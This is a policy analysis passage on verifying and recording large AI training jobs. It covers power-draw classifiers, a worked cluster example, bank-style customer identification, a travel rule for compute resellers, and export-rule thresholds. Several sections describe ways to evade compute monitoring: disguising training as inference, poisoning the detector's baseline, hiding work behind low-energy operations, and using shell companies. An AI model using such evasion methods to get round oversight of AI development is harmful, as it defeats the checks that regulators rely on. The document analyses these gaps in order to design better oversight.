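They also tried four ways of disguising training. Three barely worked against a classifier that had learned from the other disguises. The fourth mixed inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute because it makes small updates to a few added parameters. The classifier caught this disguise only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised the rate to at least 98 percent. Every disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

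*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that fits a job record more closely. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does the declared work, then flags any later current that looks different, so the software needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the same rate on each of 10,000 chips would mean over 1,000 false alarms an hour.

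The method depends heavily on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the mistake was obvious because the software sounded the alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of honest work used to set the alarm level, the software completely missed one form of hidden training. This failure is more worrying because an inspector would have had no sign of it. The software raised no extra alarms on honest work and still recognized ordinary training in Kimpson's tests. An operator could try to cause this failure by training a model while the inspector was recording.

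Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter could detect training in a whole building. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace. Their software follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility's billing meter would miss the rhythm because it typically totals energy over 15 minutes or more.

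Varying the amount of work in each training step was the best disguise. It hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the software still flagged 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small trial, training this way took 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality. The building-level results are the least certain because they rest on simulated power data. Some honest work, including inference in large batches, has a similar rhythm. A battery between the meter and the chips could also flatten the rhythm. Data centers may install batteries for ordinary reasons, and the inspector would then need another meter between the battery and the chips.

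The findings support a modest use of classifiers in a recordkeeping rule. The operator would record the declared purpose, the classifier's result and its confidence level, and would ask the customer about any mismatch between the purpose and the result. Raw readings are bulky, so the operator might keep only a sample. The evidence does not yet justify treating a mismatch as proof of a false statement, particularly for fine-tuning.

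### A 30-day training run

Tarn Labs, an invented developer, rents 10,000 accelerators for the whole of April to train a model. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the operator's measurements show an average utilization of 40 percent. The calculation is:

10,000 chips × 720 hours × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
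| Customer | Tarn Labs |
| Hardware | 10,000 accelerators on one network; 10^15 FLOP per second each at 16-bit precision |
| Start and stop | April 1 to April 30 |
| Site | Columbus, Ohio |
| Accelerator-hours | 7.2 million |
| Estimated FLOP | 1.04 × 10^25 at 40 percent utilization; upper limit 2.59 × 10^25 |
| Declared purpose | Training |
| Linked earlier jobs | None |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Tarn's model is just over that threshold, but would be under it at any utilization below 38.6 percent.

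If each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws an average of 1 kilowatt while training, the cluster draws 10 megawatts and uses 7.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in April.

A lie about time is the easiest to catch. If the operator recorded April 20 as the stop date, the accelerator-hours would fall to 4.8 million. At $2 an hour, that would support a bill of only $9.6 million, but Tarn's bank has a record of the $14.4 million Tarn actually paid. The electricity use wouldn't match either. If the cluster had stood idle for the last ten days, at 20 to 25 percent of full power, it would have used about 5.3 or 5.4 GWh in total, but the meter shows 7.2 GWh. The operator could explain the difference by claiming that another job ran in those ten days, but it would then have to invent a customer and a payment.

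A lie about utilization is much harder to catch. If the operator falsely enters 35 percent, the estimate falls to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. The invoice doesn't change, because Tarn pays the same for the chips at any utilization.

Electricity meter readings don't settle whether the figure is 35 or 40 percent either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that Nvidia's A100, an older chip, uses for each operation. At 16-bit precision it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. At those rates, Tarn's 1.04 × 10^25 operations could have used between 3.2 and 6.3 GWh. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but if the spread is similar, it would be much larger than the difference between 35 and 40 percent.

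An examiner could turn to the developer's own figures. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two methods of estimating training compute, one based on hardware, like the method above, and one based on parameters. The second usually counts about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, two to run the data forward through the model and four to work backward. A model with 170 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would come to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with customers in the EU needs an estimate anyway to know whether the presumption applies, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on how to make one. The two figures will never match exactly, and Tarn has its own motive to understate, but a large gap would give the examiner reason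 to ask why. Drafters could also avoid the problem by basing legal thresholds on accelerator-hours and official chip speeds, without counting utilization.

If the operator and Tarn falsely record the job as deployment, the bill and the monthly energy total could look right. To detect this, an examiner would need to use the faster measurements described above or ask Tarn for the token records of the users it was supposedly serving.

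Energy records are even less useful for detecting a second job hidden behind a declared one. Kimpson and colleagues showed this on an A100 with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. The honest run did its declared calculations on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The cheating run did the same number of declared calculations on numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. In the most successful pair, the declared work used about 22 percent of the chip's capacity and the hidden work was equivalent to another 41 percent. On a cluster the size of Tarn's, that would be a declared job of 5.6 × 10^24 operations and a hidden one of 1.1 × 10^25, nearly twice as large.

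This overstates the danger somewhat. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that anyone could train a leading model in 8-bit arithmetic. They also calculated that an inspector could limit hidden work to about 6 percent of capacity by re-running the declared work, provided the inspector knew the chip's clock speed and could assume that the hidden work resembled a realistic AI model. But outsiders cannot yet confirm the clock speed, and without it, re-running the work gains the inspector almost nothing.

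Invoices and energy readings would not reveal a missing link to an earlier job. If Tarn had trained the same model in March with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and loaded the checkpoint on April 1, the true total would be 1.84 × 10^25, but both months' invoices and energy readings would still be correct. If the same operator ran both jobs, its storage logs might show the file passing from one to the other. The April operator's only evidence would be a large incoming file if Tarn had used a different operator in March.

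If Tarn owns the cluster, even the false stop date is harder to disprove, because there is no invoice or rental payment, which would be the best check on it. The electric utility would still have a record that Tarn did not write, unless Tarn generated its own power. That record would show 7.2 GWh delivered to a building in Columbus in April, which is enough to contradict a claim that the chips sat idle for ten days, but not to show what they were doing.

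## How to record who the customer is, including behind resellers

The example record identifies the customer only as "Tarn Labs". An investigator would also want to know where Tarn is, who owns it, and whether it was really the company using the chips. Bank rules cover all three questions, though some of the rules are weaker than they look.

### What a bank asks before it opens an account

Section 1020.220 of the BSA rules (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*) requires a bank to have a written program for identifying its customers. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for individuals. US customers give a taxpayer number, and foreign customers can give the number of a passport or similar government document. A company must give a physical location, such as its principal place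 of business.

The bank must then check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can look at documents, such as a driver's license or a company's certified articles of incorporation. It can also compare the details with a credit bureau or public database, contact the customer, or ask other banks for references. If these checks can't verify a company's identity, the bank looks into the people who control the account. Its program must also describe when the bank will refuse or close an account because the checks failed.

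The bank keeps the customer's details, a description of each document it relied on, the results of any other checks, and a note of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. An examiner can tell from those notes whether the bank noticed problems and what it did next.

Compute operators would need to verify customers sooner than banks do. A bank must have a customer's details before it opens the account, but it can verify them within a "reasonable time" afterwards and let the customer use the account in the meantime. That is tolerable for an account that may last 20 years. Tarn's whole training run took 30 days, so a compute operator should finish its checks before it gives the customer access to a large cluster.

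The requirements are lighter for existing customers. Under a definition printed with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Anti-money laundering program requirements for financial institutions*, someone who already has an account isn't a new customer if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. When established customers order a transfer, the bank adds only their name and address to the transfer record, since it should have the rest on file.

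Banks must collect more information from people who are not established customers. If such a person orders a transfer of $3,000 or more in person, the bank must examine an identity document before accepting the order and record the document's type and number, along with a taxpayer or passport number. If the order arrives by telephone or online, section 1020.410(a)(2) in the eCFR requires the taxpayer or passport number but does not require the bank to examine a document. The bank can also accept the order after noting that the person has no such number.

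Cloud customers almost always order online, so a compute rule that copied this section would let them run jobs under unverified names. Requiring a verified account for any job large enough to need a record would be simpler. Customers who rent thousands of accelerators usually plan ahead, so they should have time to complete the verification.

### Who owns the company

Before May 2018, US banks did not have to know who owned the companies they served. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) says this let criminals and corrupt officials use the financial system anonymously. A 2016 rule, which took effect in 2018, now requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the real people behind it.

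The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets out two tests for whom a bank must record. The ownership test covers each individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company. The control test requires the company to name one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. At most four people can meet the ownership test, so a bank records between one and five people for each company. If five friends own 20 percent each, none meets the ownership test and the bank need only record the person in control.

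The person opening the account certifies who the owners are, and the bank verifies each owner's identity. But the bank may accept the company's claim that these people are the owners, unless it knows something that casts doubt on the claim. For example, the bank checks that Maria Lopez exists and was born on the stated date, but it need not check that she owns 40 percent of the company.

This test would suit compute poorly. AI start-ups often have many investors, and none may own 25 percent. Nonprofits only have to name a person in control. A company with shares registered with the US securities regulator is exempt, and if it owns 25 percent or more of another company, the bank need not name anyone for that stake. So on a plain reading, a US subsidiary of a Chinese technology company listed in New York could open an account by naming only its local manager. The November 2026 export rule depends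 on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so a compute record should list parent companies as well as people.

Banks used to have to repeat the ownership check each time a company opened another account. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, complained in 2020 that this was extremely burdensome for banks that open several accounts for a customer on the same day. In February 2026, FinCEN let banks limit the check to three occasions: when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the information it has, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. FinCEN accepted that repeat checks might produce useful information but judged them inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

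On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed making this change permanent, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number instead of an owner's Social Security number, and confirm that banks may ask about immigration status when other risk factors justify it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly.

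That seems right for cloud companies too, since one customer may open dozens of accounts for different teams. But a start-up's ownership can change with every funding round, and the compute operator may not hear about it. A drafter could drop the check for each new account and instead require one before each very large job. Asking Tarn to confirm its owners would cost very little compared with a $14.4 million bill.

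The operator's file may also matter more than it would have a few years ago. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reports that the administration has eliminated most US beneficial ownership reporting. For many companies, investigators can no longer count on a government list of owners to compare with what the customer told the operator.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

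The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have applied similar rules to cloud providers. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) describes the minimum information providers would have had to collect, which differs from the bank list in several ways.

| Minimum information | Bank account | Cloud account (2024 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Yes | Yes |
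| Date of birth | Individuals only | No |
| Taxpayer or passport number | Yes | No |
| Email address and telephone number | No | Yes |
| Means and source of payment | No | Yes |
| IP addresses, with the time of each access | No | Yes |
| Customers whose identity must be verified | All | Foreign customers |

The bank's information identifies a customer once, at the start. The cloud list identifies the customer less reliably, because anyone can get an email address, but its payment details and IP addresses (the network addresses from which people log in) also give some evidence of who is using the account later. A good compute rule would probably require both sets of information.

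The ownership test, which was close to the one for banks, covered anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Customers would have had to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and providers would have had to check periodically that their customer information was still accurate.

The proposal was limited to foreign customers because its purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using US servers. A provider could have stopped checking once it had established that the customer and all its owners were US persons, a term that included US-incorporated companies and anyone located in the United States. Providers would still have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign. Nationality is a poor basis for deciding which large AI jobs to keep records on, since many of the biggest developers are American.

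Cloud providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers. Each reseller would have needed an identification program, though it could have adopted the provider's, according to the law firm WSGR. The provider would have sent Commerce a list of its foreign resellers, certified its program every year, and handed over copies of its own and its resellers' programs within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller was not complying, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship, which is long enough for Tarn to complete its April run.

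ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the plan would be ineffective, make US cloud companies less competitive and create new privacy risks for their customers. The privacy objection has some merit, because a log of every login reveals far more about a customer than a passport number does. But a rule limited to very large jobs would affect far fewer customers, most of them companies.

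Under the proposal, Commerce could exempt a provider that ran a good enough program for detecting and preventing abuse of its services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on such programs, including one that several providers would run as a consortium. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop hacking, but less sense for recordkeeping, because an investigator trying to find out who rented 10,000 chips last April needs a name, however good the provider is at catching hackers.

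As of December 2026, the proposal still does not appear to be final. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which was the basis for the proposed duty to report foreign customers' training of large AI models. The separate customer identification duty came from the 2021 executive order.

### How the Travel Rule works

Identification at account opening covers only the customers a firm deals with directly. For payments that pass through several institutions, the Travel Rule fills the gap. It is in section 1010.410(f), which BankersOnline's *Records to be made and retained by financial institutions* reprints. For a transfer of $3,000 or more, it works like this:

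1. The sender's institution puts the details that accompanied Marsh's wire in its payment order: who the sender and recipient are, which institutions they use, the amount and the date.
2. An intermediary copies these details into its own order to the next institution, as far as it received them.
3. The recipient's institution keeps the order that reaches it. No institution sends anything to the government.

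FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010) reports that investigators had complained that banks' records were incomplete or came too slowly. The travel rule requires the sender's institution to use the customer's true name, not a code name.

An intermediary can ignore gaps in an order. It also need not preserve the order's layout, so banks can move the details between the message formats of different payment networks. The Federal Reserve's Fedwire system at first had too little room for all the details, so until it adopted a longer format, a bank could leave out the sender's name and address. The bank had to supply them within a reasonable time if a later bank in the chain needed them for a lawful request.

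The rule works differently when a business bundles its customers' payments. FinCEN gave an example in guidance it issued when the recordkeeping rules took effect in 1996. A money changer in Texas collects small orders from people sending money to relatives in Mexico and combines them into one transfer, which its bank sends to a Mexican bank for a money changer there. The Texas bank records the Texas money changer as the originator and doesn't learn the customers' names. The Texas money changer sends the customers' instructions directly to its Mexican counterpart and must keep the details of any order of $3,000 or more.

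Resellers of compute buy a large block of capacity and divide it among customers whom the operator never deals with directly.

### One job through two resellers

Suppose Tarn Labs did not rent its 10,000 accelerators directly. The operator in Columbus leased 16,000 to Pell Cloud, an invented reseller in Texas, for a year. Pell rented 12,000 of them to Sorrel Compute, another invented reseller, in Singapore, from April to June. Sorrel rented 10,000 to Tarn for April. With ordinary business records and no travel rule, each seller would know roughly this:

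| | Operator | Pell Cloud | Sorrel Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Pell Cloud | Sorrel Compute | Tarn Labs |
| Capacity sold | 16,000 accelerators for a year | 12,000 for three months | 10,000 for a month |
| Accelerator-hours sold | 140.2 million | 26.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Machines and site | Exact machines, power use and location | What the operator tells it | What Pell tells it |
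| Purpose | Resale | Resale | Training |

The operator can see the machines running but doesn't know that Tarn exists. Sorrel knows Tarn but may not know which building Tarn's job is running in. An investigator who noticed heavy power use in Columbus would have to ask the operator, then Pell, then Sorrel, which is outside the country and may not answer. If Sorrel had closed by then, there might be no record left of Tarn's name.

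If drafters treated resellers like the Texas money changer, each seller would record only its own customer, and the table would not change. This works as long as the law reaches every seller. Under FinCEN's guidance, BSA duties apply only to what financial institutions do inside the United States, so the approach can fail even for banks when a transaction crosses the border.

A travel rule for compute would instead send Tarn's details along the chain to the operator. The roles match fairly well, because the developer's request moves toward the machines as Marsh's payment moved toward Harlow's bank. Tarn corresponds to Marsh, Sorrel to Bank A, Pell to Bank B, and the operator to Bank C. Sorrel would start the message, Pell would forward it, and the operator would file it with the job record.

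The message would need a job number that stays the same at every step. Sorrel might call its customer "Tarn Labs" while its contract with Pell refers only to "order 4471", and nobody could match the two later without a common number. The operator would attach the job number to the machines it allocated, and update the entry if Sorrel moved Tarn to different ones. Giving each customer a number that all sellers use would also help. Finance already has a 20-character code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier.

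The sellers would then have to agree on a format. A workable message could have these fields:

- job number
- Tarn's name, address and company identifier
- the names of Sorrel and each later reseller
- number of accelerators, start date and expected stop date
- declared purpose and any linked earlier jobs

This is close to what banks already send, except for the last field, Tarn's declared purpose. The Travel Rule doesn't require banks to send the purpose of a payment, but the operator could use Tarn's declared purpose to check its own power readings. Tarn has told its purpose only to Sorrel, which can't make this check itself because only the operator has the readings.

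The message has to go out when Tarn gets its machines, because Pell may have leased them months before Tarn asked for any. A bank doesn't have this problem because it always has a sender before it sends a payment.

The heaviest duty would fall on the last seller, which deals with the actual user. Sorrel would have to verify Tarn's identity and start the message. Sorrel has to know whether Tarn will use the chips or rent them out again to tell whether it is the last seller. The 2024 cloud proposal offers a useful test, because it covered services on which customers can run software they choose. WSGR reads that definition as excluding companies that sell ready-made software online. If Tarn's customers could run their own training code on the cluster, Tarn would be another reseller and would have to identify them. If they only sent questions to Tarn's finished model, Tarn would be the user.

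Drafters probably shouldn't let operators ignore gaps in a message, as intermediary banks can. A bank in the middle of a chain may handle huge numbers of payments a day and can't investigate each one. An operator allocating 10,000 accelerators has few customers that large and usually gets some notice, so it could refuse to start the job until it had a complete message. This would also put pressure on Sorrel, which US regulators can't easily inspect but which has nothing to sell if the operator won't release the machines. The operator's contract with Pell would have to require complete messages, and so would Pell's contract with Sorrel.

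Resellers would have good reason to object, because an operator that learns the names of Sorrel's customers could offer them a lower price next time. Sorrel could encrypt the name before sending it, with the key held by an independent body in the United States that would release the key only in response to a lawful request. Or Sorrel could send only the job number and keep the name in its own records, which would protect its business better but still leave the investigator dependent on a company in Singapore.

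### When the identity record is wrong

Suppose Tarn is barred from renting large clusters and sets up a shell company, Larch Analytics, to rent them. Larch's articles of incorporation, taxpayer number and manager are all real. Five people each hold 20 percent of it, so it has no owner to declare under the 25 percent test. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* confirms that banks need not identify anyone under the ownership test in such a case. The operator's file could contain only genuine documents and still not mention Tarn.

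Payment records may reveal more. A company formed in March has no obvious way to pay $14.4 million in April. If Tarn pays the bill directly, the wire should carry Tarn's name and address, and the operator's bank will have a record that doesn't match the operator's customer file. If Tarn is more careful, it will first move the money to Larch's account. The operator would then see only Larch, but Larch's bank would have a record of the transfer from Tarn, which an investigator could find. Payment details are therefore worth keeping even when they look unremarkable.

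Logins can also expose a shell company, because Tarn's own engineers have to run the job. If they work from Tarn's office, their IP addresses may be traceable to it. They can hide this by connecting through another network, but they would have to do so at every login for a month. Tarn also has to transfer the finished model out, and the operator's logs may show the destination.

A single operator will miss some patterns. If the same manager is behind five new companies, each a customer of a different operator, each operator's file will look normal. Someone would have to compare the files to see the connection, and a recordkeeping duty alone doesn't require anyone to do that.

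When an account is stolen, the identity file accurately describes the account's owner but not the person using it. For example, the operator may have verified a design firm in Denver whose password a thief is now using. The firm will usually find out when the bill arrives. At $2 an hour each, even 64 accelerators running for 30 days would cost about $92,000, and an account that normally spends $500 a month would stand out well before then. Theft is therefore a more plausible way to get a small amount of compute than a large one, unless the thief steals the account of a company that already runs large clusters. Login times and IP addresses, which have no equivalent on the bank list, can show when somebody new started using the account.

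Shared accounts are harder to handle because the sharing is often legitimate. A university might have one cloud account for 40 research groups, and the operator's file would name only the university. Banks face the same question of whom to record when an employee orders a transfer for a company, and FinCEN guidance treats the company as the originator. But according to the eCFR, a bank must also keep each document granting signature authority over a deposit account, so an investigator can find out who was allowed to move the money.

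Compute operators could keep a list of the people a customer allows to start large jobs, and record which of them started each one. If several people share a login, the record won't show who started the job. Giving each person on the list a separate login would mostly solve this, and many companies already require separate logins for security. For joint projects, drafters could borrow from the bank rules on joint transfers. FinCEN lets a bank name just one of the senders in the transfer message, but the bank must keep records on all of them.

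The same list would be useful when a company trains on its own chips. There is no customer to identify in that case, and an investigator would learn nothing new from "Tarn Labs" in the customer field. The name of the person who approved the run would at least give the investigator someone to interview.

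## Which operators and jobs to cover, and how to handle split jobs

Under the BSA, a business must keep the full record of a payment if the regulations cover that kind of business and the payment is large enough. A compute rule could use the same two conditions, but the size condition would be harder to apply. The size of a training run, unlike that of a wire transfer, can be measured in several ways, and a developer can split the run into pieces that each look small.

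### Which businesses the BSA covers

The rules for banks apply to every bank in the United States, however small. Other firms count as money services businesses because of what they do, whether or not they have a license. Check cashers, currency dealers and sellers of money orders count only if they handle more than $1,000 for one person in one day, while money transmitters count at any amount.

Banks need a charter, so the government already has a list of them. It had no list of check cashers and other money services businesses (MSBs), so Congress required them to register with the Treasury. A new MSB has 180 days to register with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, and must renew every two years. Operating an unregistered money transmitting business is a federal crime.

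A grocery store that sells money orders only as the agent of a national company does not have to register. Instead, the company must list the store and update the list every January. The list gives the store's address, the services it provides, the bank it uses, and each month of the past year in which the store handled more than $100,000 of the company's business. The store must still keep its own records of large cash sales.

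No agency charters data centers, so a compute rule would need registration too. The rule could require every company with more than a set amount of computing capacity to register and to state how many accelerators of each type it has at each site. Examiners could then use these counts to check whether an operator's job records account for all of its capacity.

Resellers such as Pell and Sorrel buy capacity and resell it on their own account, so they aren't quite agents. Under the BSA, an agent that also sells its own money services has to register, and resellers should probably register for the same reason. A foreign MSB that does business in the United States must also name a US resident who can accept legal papers, and it would be useful to ask the same of Sorrel in Singapore.

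Covering every operator, the way the BSA covers every bank, would make little sense. A small bank can move a criminal's money about as well as a large one, but a university laboratory with 16 accelerators would need 51 years to do the work of Tarn's April run.

### The $3,000 threshold and attempts to lower thresholds

FinCEN and the Federal Reserve (1995) jointly adopted the recordkeeping rule for wire transfers, with its $3,000 threshold. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the threshold has fallen by more than half in real terms. Banks now keep records of many payments whose 1995 equivalents would have been too small to require them.

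The two agencies proposed a much larger cut to the threshold in October 2020. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve's *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information* (2020) would have required banks and other institutions to keep records of transfers of $250 or more that began or ended outside the United States. The agencies argued that terrorists and drug traffickers were sending small sums across borders. FinCEN proposed the same figure for the Travel Rule, and the agencies also wanted to state explicitly that the rules covered cryptocurrency.

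Within a month, the American Bankers Association asked the agencies to withdraw the plan, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020). The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, EconoTimes reports. Some commenters expected the burden on small institutions to grow, and some warned that people sending money abroad would turn to channels with less oversight. If that happened, a lower threshold could have left investigators with fewer useful records. Others thought inflation justified a higher threshold.

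The proposal then remained pending for six years. In the meantime, FinCEN (2024) invited comments on renewing the existing record rules without change. The agencies withdrew the proposal on November 9, 2026, citing the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law. A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other proposals on digital assets as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda.

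None of these reasons settles the main dispute, which was whether records of $250 payments would help investigators enough to justify the cost. This episode provides little evidence on where to set a compute threshold.

In March 2025, FinCEN issued a temporary geographic targeting order requiring MSBs in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than $200, instead of the usual $10,000. The order did not change the $3,000 threshold for transfer records. Businesses in Texas and California sued, arguing among other things that FinCEN had skipped public comment and ignored costs that could close small shops. Federal judges in both states temporarily blocked enforcement against businesses that had sued. In September 2025, FinCEN issued a new order with a $1,000 threshold.

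Temporary orders of this kind may still be worth copying. A regulator that suspected smuggled chips in one region could lower the compute threshold there for a few months without burdening operators elsewhere. Given the lawsuits, it should probably estimate the cost first.

### How the BSA treats split transactions

To address structuring, the BSA sometimes requires the institution to add split transactions together, and it makes splitting a crime if the customer does it to evade certain rules. Neither provision applies to every record.

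Section 1010.313 of the regulations applies to cash reports, not to recordkeeping. A bank must add up cash transactions at all its branches over one business day if it knows that they are by or for the same person. Two $6,000 deposits on Monday therefore require a report, but one on Monday and one on Tuesday do not.

Under the record rule for money orders and similar instruments, a seller must also treat purchases made at the same time as one purchase, and must combine purchases made on the same day if an employee knows about them. The rule for bank transfers, section 1020.410(a) in the eCFR, has no such requirement. If Ellen Marsh had sent Harlow two wires of $2,500 on March 2, Bank A would not have had to keep a transfer record of either.

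Marsh might have committed a crime, though, depending on why she did it. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime, called structuring, to split transactions to evade cash reports, even if the pieces fall on different days or at different banks. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended the offense to splitting transactions to evade certain recordkeeping rules, including the ones for funds transfers.

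| Rule | Must the institution add up the pieces? | Can splitting to evade the rule be a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports over $10,000 | Yes, over one business day, if it knows of them | Yes |
| Records of cash sales of money orders, from $3,000 | Yes, if bought together, or on the same day with an employee's knowledge | Yes |
| Records of transfers, from $3,000 | No | Yes |

The matching regulation, section 1010.314, is narrower than the statute because it covers only cash reports. A compute recordkeeping rule copied from the regulation would therefore have no structuring offense.

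Prosecutors have to prove the customer's purpose, which can be difficult. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for just under $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still show that a customer knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

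### Measuring work or capacity

A compute threshold could measure how much calculation a customer does, in FLOP, or how fast the customer's chips can calculate. US export controls already have a measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, the formula is:

TPP = top speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Each of Tarn's accelerators can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 16,000 (1,000 × 16). Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If the two figures differ, the higher one counts. TPP can be summed over many chips, so Tarn's 10,000 accelerators have a total TPP of 160 million.

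The Commerce Department has often used TPP to sort individual chips. Under a January 2026 rule, it would consider case by case exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Among the rule's conditions, the recipient had to run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

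A FLOP threshold is closer to what regulators worry about, because more training compute generally produces a more capable model, whether the work takes one month or ten. But the operator doesn't know the total at the start, and the estimate depends on a utilization figure that is hard to check. The drafter also has to choose the period over which to add up compute.

A TPP threshold is much easier to apply. The operator knows which chips it is about to allocate and can look up their top speeds, so it can open a record before the job starts. But TPP ignores time. A customer who takes 10,000 chips for an afternoon counts the same as one who keeps them for a year, and a customer can stay just below the threshold indefinitely.

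Neither measure separates AI training from other heavy computing. A weather simulation on 10,000 chips would also exceed a TPP threshold, so the declared purpose in the job record would have to distinguish it from AI training.

### The November 2026 export rule

The most important US threshold for rented compute is based on capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The Treasury, which also runs the BSA, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

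The export license the rule requires depends on how much compute a data center provides to companies from China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The threshold is "significant" compute, which means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company counts as being from one of those places if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the company itself is headquartered elsewhere.

The rule covers some forms of splitting. Morrison Foerster explains that the total can be counted across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. Indirect access also counts, so adding a reseller doesn't avoid the threshold either.

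The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after its chips arrive, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to compute for "an entity" in one sentence of its introduction and for "companies" in others. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s from the same data center, each company is below the threshold, but their combined total is far above it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to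 consider commenting by January 19, 2027 on the threshold and how to aggregate compute.

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is broader than the bank rule, which requires banks to identify owners of 25 percent or more.

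The rule amends part 762 of the export regulations, which requires companies to keep records of exports and transfers, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence. These could show an investigator where the chips went and what the exporter knew about a data center's customers, but they wouldn't record what each customer ran. The bureau's summary of the new rule mentions no duty to log individual jobs. Still, a data center will need to count the capacity it gives each corporate group, if only to know when it is approaching the threshold.

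The threshold corresponds to a fairly small number of chips. The figures below use Nvidia's published top speeds, not the higher speeds it lists for calculations that skip zeros.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| Tarn's accelerators | 16,000 | 750 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | About 200 |

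Three racks of B300s, at 72 to a rack, would exceed the threshold, and Tarn's cluster exceeds it more than 13 times over. But 750 of Tarn's accelerators at 40 percent utilization would need 386 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold covers customers who are far from training a very large model.

It will include more of them as chips improve, just as inflation has brought more payments over the $3,000 threshold. TPP may exaggerate the improvement, though. The B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and 200 B300s would do 16-bit work about a third more slowly than 750 of Tarn's accelerators. Drafters should probably set a date for reviewing the number, as Egan and Heim suggested for their FLOP threshold.

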